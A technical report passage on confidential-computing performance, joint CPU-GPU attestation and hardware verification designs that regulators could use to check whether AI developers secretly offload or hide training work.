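The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 percent of its normal rate. Data in the GPU's memory is unencrypted, so protection adds almost no delay until the GPU has to communicate with the CPU or another GPU.

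Protection adds a fixed delay to every command from the CPU. Asad and Grunseid found that it increased the time to launch one kernel on a single GPU from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. With all eight GPUs in one protected group, each launch took about 31 microseconds.

One test used a program that imitates a language model producing one token, which takes about 181 commands. Protection increased the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The program then recorded the whole sequence as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can start with a single command, and the protected time fell to 2.59 milliseconds, compared with 2.50 unprotected. Asad and Grunseid estimate the added time by multiplying the number of commands by 12 microseconds. For the version without the graph, that gives only 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured increase was 3.7, so 12 microseconds per command is better read as a minimum.

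Protection can also make the CPU wait. Normally, a program asks the GPU to return a result and prepares the next task while the result is being copied. In confidential mode, the copy request can block the program until the data arrives, which leaves the GPU idle. This accounts for most of the 30 to 40 percent loss on a single GPU. Moving the waiting to a separate CPU thread and recording the commands as graphs reduced the loss to below 1 percent. These changes affect software inside the CVM, so a regulator would have to review them with the rest of the image.

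Communication between GPUs is the other main source of slowdown. On the B200s, encrypting NVLink reduced the bandwidth of direct copies by 11 to 18 percent, and a short message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. In an ordinary server, the switch chips that connect the GPUs can also add up the GPUs' results in transit, but in confidential mode the GPUs have to do the additions themselves. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that Blackwell's protected area excludes the switches, which receive only encrypted numbers and so cannot add them.

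Asad and Grunseid's bandwidth figures are hard to reconcile with their claim that encrypted traffic between GPUs caused the entire training slowdown. The bandwidth of the operation that combines results from several GPUs fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, so the operation took about 19 percent longer. For this to add 1.85 seconds to a step, the GPUs would have to spend almost 10 of the original 13.95 seconds on such operations. That would leave about 4 seconds for arithmetic that would take 3.9 seconds even at the B200's theoretical peak, which real training rarely approaches.

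Hopper GPUs do not encrypt their NVLink connections, yet Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 9 to 13 microseconds to each small exchange between them, almost as much as the 10 to 15 on Blackwell. This is further evidence against blaming the training slowdown on NVLink encryption. Fixed setup time and the loss of the switch shortcut probably explain a good part of it.

### How other measurements compare

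NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises confidential inference at up to 98 percent of normal performance. Its table for a B300 server shows throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent, and only two of the 14 configurations reached 98 percent. NVIDIA used software with fixes for confidential mode. Yin and Wang, of the confidential computing company Phala, used more standard software on a B300 and usually measured throughput losses of 13 to 28 percent, but only 1 percent under a light, steady load.

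Researchers with less commercial interest in the results have mostly tested the older H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, report throughput gaps of 11.5 to 21.1 percent on Google Cloud, measured relative to the slower, protected speed. Relative to the unprotected speed, the baseline in most other studies, the loss is 10 to 17 percent. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) of ETH Zurich found losses of 4 to 8 percent on an H100 rented on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

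Some recent systems lost much more speed. Verma and Drean ran a large model, Kimi K2.6, on eight B300s with software that had no fixes for confidential mode. The time between tokens rose by 49 percent with 32 requests at once and by 118 percent with one. Schambach and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 35 to 62.8 percent for EnclaveX, which pairs an H200 with Intel Xeon 6900-series processors. They also found that the time between tokens rose by 35 to 74 percent, which suggests that they too divided the lost speed by the protected speed. If so, the loss on the usual measure was about 26 to 39 percent. They used an 8-billion-parameter model with short prompts, and their result is close to the loss for an untuned model of the same size on the B200.

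For training on recent GPUs, the only other measurements here come from Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, which also sells confidential AI services. They tested fine-tuning, both of all a model's weights and with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They give the loss in throughput, which looks smaller than the same slowdown expressed as time. The table converts the results to both measures:

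| Training run | GPUs | Extra time for the same work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | Eight B200s | 13% | 12% |
| The same model, FP8 | Eight B200s | 24% | 19% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | Eight B200s | 11% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | Eight B300s | 27% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | Eight B300s | 42% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | Eight H200s | 22% | 18% |
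| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | Eight H200s | 48% | 32% |

Tinfoil's higher figures deserve some weight because they run against the company's commercial interest, although each comes from a single run per mode. LoRA loses the most speed because it reduces the GPU's arithmetic but still needs much of the same coordination from the CPU. A large training run keeps its GPUs busier and should lose less speed. An operator planning to train all of a model's weights on one Blackwell server might reasonably allow for 10 to 25 percent more time. A run across many servers could lose more speed, because confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory.

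Earlier work on Hopper shows that the slowdown shrinks when each command gives the GPU more work. Yang, Sonji and Jog trained six image-recognition networks on an H100 for *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 24 percent on average with batches of 64 images, but by only 7.3 percent with batches of 1,024.

Joint protection can take a larger share of a faster GPU's speed. Yin and Wang found that the same model and software lost about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000, a less powerful Blackwell GPU, and 26 percent on a B300. The B300 finished its arithmetic sooner, but the delays in communicating with the CPU did not shrink in proportion. The next generation of GPUs could lose an even larger share unless the connection to the CPU also improves.

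### Memory-heavy work on the CPU

An offloaded optimizer also has to read and write the host's encrypted memory. In the 41-billion-parameter example, memory speed already makes the update take at least a little over a second, so even a modest loss of that speed matters.

Chrapek and colleagues measured how much TDX slows inference by running Llama 2 models entirely on Intel CPUs, which have to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. On one processor, TDX added 5.5 to 10.7 percent overhead compared with the same machine without virtualization. Part of that comes from using any virtual machine, and TDX added only 3 to 7 percent compared with an ordinary one.

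With two processors, as in a DGX B300, the overhead rose to 12 to 24 percent. The connection between the processors encrypts everything that crosses it, and TDX's software ignored instructions to keep data in the memory nearest the processor using it. A setting that divides each processor's memory into smaller regions made this problem much worse, raising the overhead from about 5 to 42 percent in one test. TDX also ignored requests for 1 GB memory pages, which help a processor find data faster, and this slowed processing by up to 5 percent.

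The Adam optimizer could avoid much of the traffic between processors if the software placed the data so that each CPU updated half the parameters in its own memory. These tests used the previous generation of Xeons, and newer software may handle placement better.

Results for AMD's SEV-SNP vary even more with the type of work. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports 0.77 percent overhead for matrix-vector multiplication. In *Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), a database query took 2.25 times as many processor cycles under SEV-SNP but only 1.23 times as many instructions. The difference came largely from slower memory access, including checks of the Reverse Map Table.

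The Adam optimizer should slow down much less than the database because it can access memory in order. The matrix test probably understates Adam's slowdown, though, because processor speed limited that test more than memory did.

*Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) compared both technologies without GPUs. A CVM's first allocation of memory was up to 92 percent slower because the CVM had to accept each memory page. This would slow a training program mainly at startup, because the program can keep the optimizer's data in the same memory for the whole run. Heavy network traffic slowed by up to 60 percent. That matters little for training on text, because a million tokens at 4 bytes each take up only 4 MB, but it could matter more for video or high-resolution images.

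### How fast data crosses the encrypted link

On the H100, Yang and colleagues measured a top speed of 3.03 GB per second through the staging buffers, just below the 3.36 GB per second at which one of their CPU's cores could encrypt. Newer servers are usually faster, but the results differ widely:

| Transfer from CPU to GPU | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | 51.6 GB/s | About 10 GB/s in one test, 3.5 in another |
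| B300, Yin and Wang, one process | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| B300, Yin and Wang, several processes | 55.6 GB/s | 34.2 GB/s |
| B300, Verma and Drean, pinned memory | 55.7 GB/s | 4 to 11 GB/s |
| B300, Verma and Drean, ordinary memory | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

The two B200 figures probably differ because the tests moved data in different ways. Programs normally speed up transfers with pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that the GPU can read it directly. The GPU cannot do this in confidential mode, where Verma and Drean found that pinned memory was slower and less consistent than ordinary memory. Yin and Wang measured about 5 GB per second with one test program and more than 11 with another on the same RTX Pro 6000 system. The choice of test program alone can therefore change the measured speed by more than a factor of two, but this does not confirm why the B200 figures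 differ.

The method also determines how far an operator can raise the speed. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption for each GPU used only about one CPU core at a time. Extra threads did not help, and with 16 threads the transfer speed to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB per second. Yin and Wang got around this by opening eight contexts, which are separate sessions between a program and the GPU. This cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Creating the sessions took about 5 seconds, which is negligible for a training run that lasts weeks.

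### One optimizer step for 41 billion parameters

Suppose a developer trains the 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs and has the host apply Adam's update. The 82 GB of gradients and 82 GB of new weights divide evenly, so each GPU sends and receives 10.25 GB per step. At the unprotected speed of 51.6 GB per second, the transfers take

$$\frac{2\times10.25}{51.6}\approx 0.4\ \text{seconds}.$$

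At 10 GB per second they take about 2 seconds, and at 3.5 GB per second almost 6. With several processes, Yin and Wang reached 34 GB per second to the GPU and 40 back to the host, which would cut the time to about 0.6 seconds. These times all assume that the eight GPUs can transfer data at once without slowing one another.

The B200 measurements include a training step for a model of the same size, so the transfer times can be compared with real GPU times. The next table adds the CPU's update, which takes about 1.1 seconds without protection and an estimated 1.3 seconds with it, based on the overheads Chrapek and colleagues found on two processors.

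| Case | GPU work | Transfers | CPU update | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14.0 s | 0.4 s | 1.1 s | 15.5 s | |
| Protected, several processes | 15.8 s | 0.6 s | 1.3 s | 17.7 s | 14% |
| Protected, 10 GB/s | 15.8 s | 2.1 s | 1.3 s | 19.2 s | 24% |
| Protected, 3.5 GB/s | 15.8 s | 5.9 s | 1.3 s | 23.0 s | 48% |

Protection made the step 13 percent longer without offloading. With offloading, the increase could range from 14 to 48 percent, depending mainly on how the program moves its data.

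These totals assume that each stage waits for the one before it. ZeRO-Offload normally sends gradients to the host while the GPUs are still computing the backward pass. That pass takes about two-thirds of the GPUs' time, or 10 seconds here, so even the slowest link could deliver the gradients before the pass ends. But a program written for ordinary GPUs may lose this overlap in confidential mode, because each copy can block the CPU thread that requested it. An honest developer who offloads would probably have to rewrite this part of the program to avoid the larger slowdowns.

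A larger batch would also help. The GPUs' measured speed implies that each step processed about 280,000 tokens. With a million tokens per step, the protected GPU work would take about 56 seconds, while the transfers would still take 2 seconds at 10 GB per second. Transfer time would fall from 13 percent of GPU time to less than 4 percent.

### What the slowdown means for hidden offloading

Suppose the developer declares that the GPUs run the optimizer but secretly moves it to the host, perhaps to fit a larger model into the same GPUs. The encrypted link could add several seconds to each step, which makes this less attractive. But the developer could reduce the delay with the same methods an honest operator would use.

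Some kinds of cheating barely use the link. A developer who wanted to replace 1 percent of the weights would send each GPU only about 0.1 GB, which takes a hundredth of a second at 10 GB per second. The developer could also do the forbidden work on servers that never attest, with confidential mode off and no slowdown. Protection therefore most reliably slows down operators who comply.

Because the slowdown from protection varies, a regulator would find it hard to detect hidden offloading from the length of each step. Honest runs that trained all of a model's weights slowed by 11 to 27 percent in the tests above. If a declared run should take 15.8 seconds per step and takes 19, the developer could attribute the extra time to protection. The same uncertainty complicates compute accounting, where a hidden share of just 1 percent can matter.

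Confidential mode makes the developer's explanation harder to check. According to Asad and Grunseid, this mode disables NVIDIA's tools for recording what each GPU program does and restricts precise timers, because an attacker could use both to learn secrets. The regulator could still time whole steps from the CPU. It could then run the approved image on a similar server of its own, with the same model size and batch, and compare the developer's times with its own.

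## Where can joint attestation be deployed today?

A developer can buy or rent an eight-GPU server that supports joint attestation. In autumn 2026, cloud providers began renting 72-GPU racks that NVIDIA designed to be protected as a single unit. Training across many servers is much harder because protected Blackwell GPUs cannot exchange data directly with network cards.

### Single servers

A CPU and a GPU that each have a confidential mode may still not work together, because the firmware, hypervisor, Linux kernel and driver must all support the combination. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the hardware the company has validated for running containers in confidential VMs. The CPUs are AMD's Milan and Genoa and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids (the DGX B300 uses Granite Rapids). The GPUs are the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000.

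The B300 is not on that list, but it works with TDX, since NVIDIA ran its own confidential inference benchmark on B300s in a TDX machine. Intel has validated its joint attestation service with the H100 and B200, and its client software also accepts the H200 and B100.

NVIDIA's list of validated processors includes Milan, although Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from a Milan processor. A regulator should therefore not take "validated" to mean "secure enough for an inspection".

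As a condition of its support for containers, NVIDIA also requires operators to put every GPU on the server in confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine. A developer who follows this rule has no GPUs left for a second, unreported virtual machine. But NVIDIA's release notes also describe servers that host several CVMs with one GPU each, so a regulator who wants one CVM per server would have to require it.

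### Grace, Vera and the 72-GPU racks

Many of NVIDIA's largest systems use its own Arm-based CPUs instead of Intel's or AMD's. The older one, Grace, cannot run a CVM. Arm's counterpart to TDX and SEV-SNP is its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, NVIDIA finalized Grace's design before Arm had fully ratified CCA.

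NVIDIA has since found another way to include Grace machines. On October 21, 2026, it launched Confidential Bare Metal, for servers that run without a hypervisor, and extended its confidential computing support to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack (新浪网, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). Grace has no CVM feature, so the evidence about the host presumably comes from measurements of the software it boots.

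NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes bare metal as a way for AI labs to operate and verify the machines themselves while keeping the infrastructure provider out. That suits a lab that distrusts its cloud company. But in an inspection, the lab is the prover, so the regulator would need to require a locked operating system that the lab cannot log in to. Bare metal does help with completeness, because the boot record covers the software that controls all of the server's cores and memory.

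The cloud company Lambda also rents servers without a hypervisor and lets customers use the TPM to attest the software. Lambda keeps control of the baseboard management controller, which handles the boot sequence. A regulator would therefore have to trust Lambda and that controller's firmware as well.

TechSpot reports that Vera, the successor to Grace, supports confidential computing on both the CPU and the GPU. Each Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 36 Vera CPUs and 72 Rubin GPUs, and NVIDIA describes the whole rack, including the connections between chips, as one security domain. A regulator would still need to learn whether a rack produces one report or a separate one for each of its 108 processors, and which software each report covers. Intel's joint service would be little help here, because it checks TDX quotes and accepts at most eight GPUs per request.

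The racks themselves are no longer just an announcement:

- In January 2026, NVIDIA announced rack-scale confidential computing and promised systems for the second half of the year, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports.
- Oracle made the racks generally available in October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026).
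- Amazon followed on December 1, as Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, announced.
- NVIDIA now ships more than 1,000 racks a month, or 72,000 GPUs, as 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reports.

A customer who rents a rack may not be able to turn on confidential mode. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists 11 cloud providers that are "adopting" NVIDIA's confidential computing, including CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and Lambda. It does not list Amazon or Oracle. A regulator should ask each provider which modes it has enabled, and test those modes.

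| System | Host CPU | Joint protection in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, H200, B200 or RTX Pro 6000 | Intel or AMD | Validated by NVIDIA |
| Eight H100s or H200s | Intel or AMD | Validated, but NVLink is unencrypted |
| Eight B200s | Intel or AMD | Validated by NVIDIA |
| Eight B300s | Intel | Works in published tests |
| Rubin NVL8 server | Intel in NVIDIA's own version | Support announced in October |
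| Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack | NVIDIA Grace | Support announced in October, but the CPU cannot run a CVM |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | NVIDIA Vera | Racks are shipping, and clouds are still adopting the protection |
| DGX Spark desktop computer | Arm CPU in the GB10 chip | None |

### Faster hosts make offloading easier

Vera could change the economics of offloading. TechSpot gives up to 1.8 TB per second for the link between a Vera CPU and its GPUs. In the 41-billion-parameter example, eight GPUs would share four Vera CPUs, and each CPU would exchange 41 GB of gradients and weights per step. At full speed this takes

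$$\frac{41}{1{,}800}\approx 0.02\ \text{seconds},$$

compared with about 2 seconds through a B200's staging buffers at 10 GB per second. NVIDIA advertises nearly the same performance with protection on. If that holds for this link, most of the transfer delay disappears for honest and hidden offloading alike.

The CPU's update would probably be faster too, since memory speed limits it. *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reports that a Vera server tested by Tom's Hardware had much more memory bandwidth than a server with two Xeon 6 processors. Oracle also rents out Vera CPUs without GPUs. These machines would not appear in an inventory of accelerators, yet they could hold a model's optimizer data and update its weights. Oracle plans to connect other Rubin GPUs to pairs of Xeon 6 processors, so a regulator may have to check both Vera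 and Xeon hosts in one company's data centers.

### Other companies' accelerators

Intel's joint service attests only NVIDIA's GPUs, and an SEV-SNP report contains no evidence about an AMD GPU in the same server. In November 2025, Google introduced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs in a protected environment. But Google designs the TPU, operates the data center and owns the model, so a regulator would depend on Google, the prover, for much of the evidence.

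A Chinese developer that uses only domestic processors and accelerators has none of the Intel, AMD or NVIDIA keys that these services check. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore need two sets of certificates and verification software, and each side would have to examine the other's.

### Training across many servers

In an ordinary cluster, a network card reads data directly from a GPU's memory and sends it to a card in another server, which writes it into a GPU there. Engineers call this remote direct memory access (RDMA). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains that the B200's confidential mode blocks it completely, so the data has to take a longer route:

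1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and copies it to a staging buffer in its host's memory.
2. The CVM on that host decrypts the data, encrypts it again for the network and passes it to a network card.
3. The CVM on the receiving host decrypts it and encrypts it for the destination GPU.
4. The destination GPU copies the data into its protected memory and decrypts it.

The two PCIe transfers use the same slow path as offloading. Suppose a developer puts one copy of the 41-billion-parameter model on each of many eight-GPU servers and combines the gradients after every step. With a common method, each server sends and receives about twice the size of the gradients, or 164 GB in each direction. Each GPU's share is 20.5 GB each way. A 400-gigabit network card, a common speed in Blackwell servers, could move this in about 0.4 seconds. Through the staging buffers at 10 GB per second, it would take

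$$\frac{2\times20.5}{10}\approx 4.1\ \text{seconds},$$

if the two directions have to take turns, which is likely because the encryption for each GPU uses only about one CPU core at a time. A protected step took 15.8 seconds on one server, so the extra traffic could lengthen it by a quarter.

This is an estimate, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers. A well-written program could hide much of the delay by sending gradients during the backward pass. The delay would be harder to hide for a model too big for one server, because its GPUs have to exchange intermediate results between servers during both the forward and backward passes, and they often cannot continue until those results arrive.

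Sending all traffic between servers through the CVM has one benefit for a regulator. The approved software could hash the gradients it sends and refuse connections to unattested machines, and the network cards would need no new features.

Direct device assignment would remove the detour if the GPU and the network card both supported it. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. Until a vendor demonstrates direct assignment on a multi-server training run, a regulator should plan for the slower route. Once it is available, the data will bypass the host again, and the regulator will need attestation reports from the network cards.

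Larger racks reduce the problem because the GPUs inside them communicate over NVLink. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would require 12,500 eight-GPU servers but only about 1,400 racks with 72 GPUs each. Training at that scale would still send a lot of data between racks.

### What companies use it for

Most commercial deployments, including WhatsApp's message summaries, protect inference. NVIDIA says its GPUs will also support Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for Apple's devices. Sina reports that the AI company Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault service.

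Some deployments resemble an inspection more closely because they have to protect data from the server's owner. Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs to protect a model's weights on customers' own premises. The speech software company Deepgram and the security company Fortanix do the same for voice models. Like a treaty inspector, the owner of the weights has to rely on a processor in someone else's building, although an ordinary business customer is much less likely than a state to attack that processor in a laboratory.

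Manifold Labs goes further and rents out machines whose owners are anonymous. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes how the company prevents owners from changing the software. Manifold gives each owner a CVM image with an encrypted disk. A small program in the startup files sends a TDX quote to a key server, which releases the disk key only if the measurements match the expected values, so the disk stays locked if the owner has altered the kernel or firmware.

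The key server also ties each CVM to the internet address from which it first attested. If the address changes, the CVM is permanently inaccessible and the owner has to request a new one. This makes it harder to copy a CVM to another site, but the address is weak evidence of location, since an owner could forward traffic from the old address.

Machine owners on Manifold have a reason to cooperate, because a machine that fails attestation receives no paid work. A developer with a secret training run would leave attestation off, so a regulator would need some other penalty for machines that never report.

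No large training run is publicly known to have used joint protection. The protected training tests on recent GPUs described above each used a single eight-GPU server. By comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in Oracle's cloud, according to 24/7 Wall St.

A developer that trains on its own servers has little commercial reason to accept the slowdown, since it already controls the machines. A developer that rents servers might want to keep its weights hidden from the cloud company. When servers are rented, the cloud company could also be a useful witness for a regulator, because it knows which servers it owns and where they are.

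### Running protected servers

Operators have more trouble finding faults without NVIDIA's usual profiling tools. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands, and a regulator would normally reject a GPU in that mode. An engineer investigating a slow run might therefore have to take a server out of the attested cluster, find the fault, and restart the server in the approved configuration.

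The restrictions also affect automatic tuning. Some AI software times several versions of a GPU program and keeps the fastest, but in confidential mode the usual timer can return negative values. Asad and Grunseid switched to a different clock. They also rebooted between tests, because earlier work could leave a GPU in a faulty state that slowed it. One early test showed a 16 percent slowdown for a workload that actually slowed by 2 percent.

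Operators need to check their firmware regularly against NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists the supported combinations of GPU firmware, driver and confidential mode. With version 1.6.0 of the firmware for eight-GPU Hopper servers, a GPU could lose its connection to the host during startup in Protected PCIe mode, so NVIDIA recommends version 1.7.0. After moving to version 1.8.0 or later, an operator cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This reassures regulators because it stops operators from reinstalling old firmware to exploit a known flaw, but it also adds risk for operators, who cannot go back if the new version causes trouble in the middle of a run.

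Every new version also needs a matching list of correct measurements from NVIDIA, signed with a valid certificate. In Intel's sample token, the certificate for the driver's list expires in December 2027, and the one for the startup firmware expires two months earlier. A regulator would need NVIDIA to keep renewing these certificates for as long as anyone trains on the hardware.

A large cluster would depend heavily on NVIDIA's service. If 1,250 servers each attested hourly, they would send 30,000 requests a day. Intel warns that NVIDIA does not guarantee its service to customers without an access key and may limit their requests. An outage can last long enough for the regulator's random number to expire. If the regulator counts every missing report as a failed check, a fault at NVIDIA could make a whole compliant data center look suspicious. The agreement should allow a grace period and let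 operators store signed GPU reports for later checking.

Software support is also uneven. NVIDIA specifies Ubuntu 25.10 for the host and notes that Red Hat still labels confidential GPU features in OpenShift a technology preview. Developers who run clusters without virtualization would have to add a hypervisor or switch to the new bare-metal mode.

Older machines, such as those with A100 GPUs or Grace CPUs, lack the necessary hardware, and no update can add it. NVIDIA's small DGX Spark does not support confidential computing either, although a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* attributes this to its particular chip. For these machines, a regulator would have to rely on boot records, physical inspection or estimates of their computing power, or else bar them from large training runs.

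### Who would require it?

Demand for joint attestation so far comes mainly from customers who want to protect their data or models. Export controls are an obvious way to require it by law, but they focus on where AI chips go and who uses them. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips and computers containing them to have a location verification mechanism before export. An exporter could meet that requirement with a GPU that answers timed challenges, without any evidence about the software on the host.

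Chipmakers could use their sales contracts to require large buyers to turn on joint attestation and keep the reports. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it was expanding its export compliance programs to strengthen oversight of how customers sell, deploy and access its technology. But a chipmaker would have little reason to require joint attestation unless governments or other customers insisted, because the requirement would make its products slower and harder to run.

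The draft standards from engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA define formats for attestation evidence and results but don't require anyone to attest. They could still save a regulator work, because a rule can refer to an existing format instead of defining a new one.

Whether such a rule covered the host would depend on its wording. If it required attestation only from "AI chips", a developer could comply with GPU reports alone, and the Xeon or Vera processors beside the GPUs would remain unchecked. A rule for whole servers would need to name the acceptable CPU generations and firmware, cover CPU-only machines that take part in training, and set a date after which developers could no longer use older hosts for regulated runs.

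## Could a verifier cover the host without trusting it?

Joint attestation requires a regulator to trust processors that the developer owns and may have tampered with. An alternative is to treat the CPU as untrusted and monitor its connections. A host can affect a training run only by exchanging data with the GPUs, other servers or storage, and it draws power while it works. A regulator could put its own equipment on those connections.

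### A guard on the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a small second processor. The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the rest of the server. It can read the data and instructions passing in either direction, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about the AI chip's work. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys. The circuit could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be open source so that rival states could examine it.

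In Petrie and Aarne's design, a component they call an "interlock" sits on the accelerator's main data path and is the only route into the accelerator. This would close the gap Baker and colleagues described, in which a CPU sends unlogged commands to a compliant GPU. The CPU could still send any command, but the interlock would record or block it.

The interlock can also count the operations behind a model, even when thousands of accelerators contribute to it:

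1. Each interlock counts the operations its own accelerator has performed since it was switched on.
2. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its full list of counts.
3. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own list. For those already on it, the interlock keeps the higher count, so it never counts the same work twice.
4. The interlock hashes any data from outside the system and lists it as unexplained input.

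The host is outside the system, so its results fall under step 4. Petrie and Aarne worry that a developer could pass off the results of another training run as ordinary input. They suggest that an auditor vouch for large inputs, or that the interlock delay them. Small amounts could enter freely as long as the interlock logs the total.

An offloaded optimizer would stand out in this log. In the 41-billion-parameter example, the host returns 82 GB of new weights at every step, while a batch of a million text tokens takes only 4 MB. An honest developer who offloads the optimizer would need a way to explain the 82 GB.

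The guarantee processor could check the host's update itself. Petrie and Aarne already propose that it repeat random samples of the accelerator's calculations, and the same idea suits Adam because each parameter's update is independent of the others. To follow one parameter in 1,000, the interlocks would need to store

$$41\times10^{6}\times12\ \text{bytes}=492\ \text{MB},$$

or about 62 MB for each of the eight GPUs. They would note the sampled gradients as they leave, apply Adam's formula, and compare the results with the weights that return. A host that replaced 1 percent of the weights at random would change about 410,000 of the sampled ones. The developer would have to declare the optimizer's settings and the location of each parameter, and could not be allowed to know which parameters were in the sample.

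An agreement could also ban offloading. The interlock would then encrypt the gradients so that only other interlocks could read them.

Even a perfect interlock would miss work that never reaches an accelerator. A host could train a small model by itself, or pass the gradients it receives to an undeclared machine. The interlock would record that the gradients left, but not what happened to them afterwards.

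### Where to put the guard

An interlock closer to the accelerator can check more of the host's influence but is harder to install. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside engineers to start, because companies can swap in a card from another manufacturer. Current cards can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second.

However, this location has a serious drawback for host computation, because the PCIe traffic between the CPUs and GPUs in a DGX B300 does not pass through the cluster network cards. A guarded network card would put the governance boundary around the whole server, with the untrusted CPU inside it, so an offloaded optimizer's gradients and weights would never cross it.

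The enclosure involves a similar choice, since it could surround one chip, a server, a rack or even an entire data center. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design, but someone will need to open them more often. Meta's training run for Llama 3, which Petrie and Aarne cite, had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, and hardware caused most of the unexpected ones. A sealed rack would therefore need spare GPUs or an inspector on call.

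In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a retrofitted version of the guard could be in use within two to four years if integration proved straightforward. They expected that if chipmakers had to build the guard into new accelerators, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier development.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

The boundary can also go around the whole data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway on the connections between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the data that passes through and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data.

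Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must deliver the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the same output. If a fraction $p$ of the records are false, checking $k$ of them finds at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of detecting a developer who misreports one record in 1,000.

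Neither the developer nor the verifier has to trust a processor made by the other. Passive optical splitters copy the light in each fiber, so the developer can check that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that the hashes are genuine.

A developer could also hide messages in the parts of network traffic that carry no content, such as connection numbers or the gaps between packets. To prevent this, the gateway overwrites the numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the new numbers must be unpredictable, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two.

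The largest remaining leak is in the answers that AI models give to users. Repeating a computation may give slightly different results, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could encode about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak

$$200{,}000\times2{,}000\times0.1=4\times10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

At that rate, the entire 41-billion-parameter model would leak in about four and a half hours. Cankaya and colleagues note that this estimate assumes full use of the cluster and complete control of its outputs. Software that gives exactly repeatable results could prevent most of the leakage.

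The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Its designers expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

The fingerprints cover CPUs and GPUs equally, because the gateway treats the cluster as a black box. If host CPUs helped to train a forbidden model, sending its weights out as ordinary traffic would leave a hash that the developer might have to explain. But the developer could still train the model and use it inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway prevents the export of results rather than the hidden work, and they are developing taps for the network between servers. Those taps would still miss the PCIe traffic between a CPU and the GPUs in the same server.

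### Measuring the GPU's current

Training also changes how much electricity a GPU draws from moment to moment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

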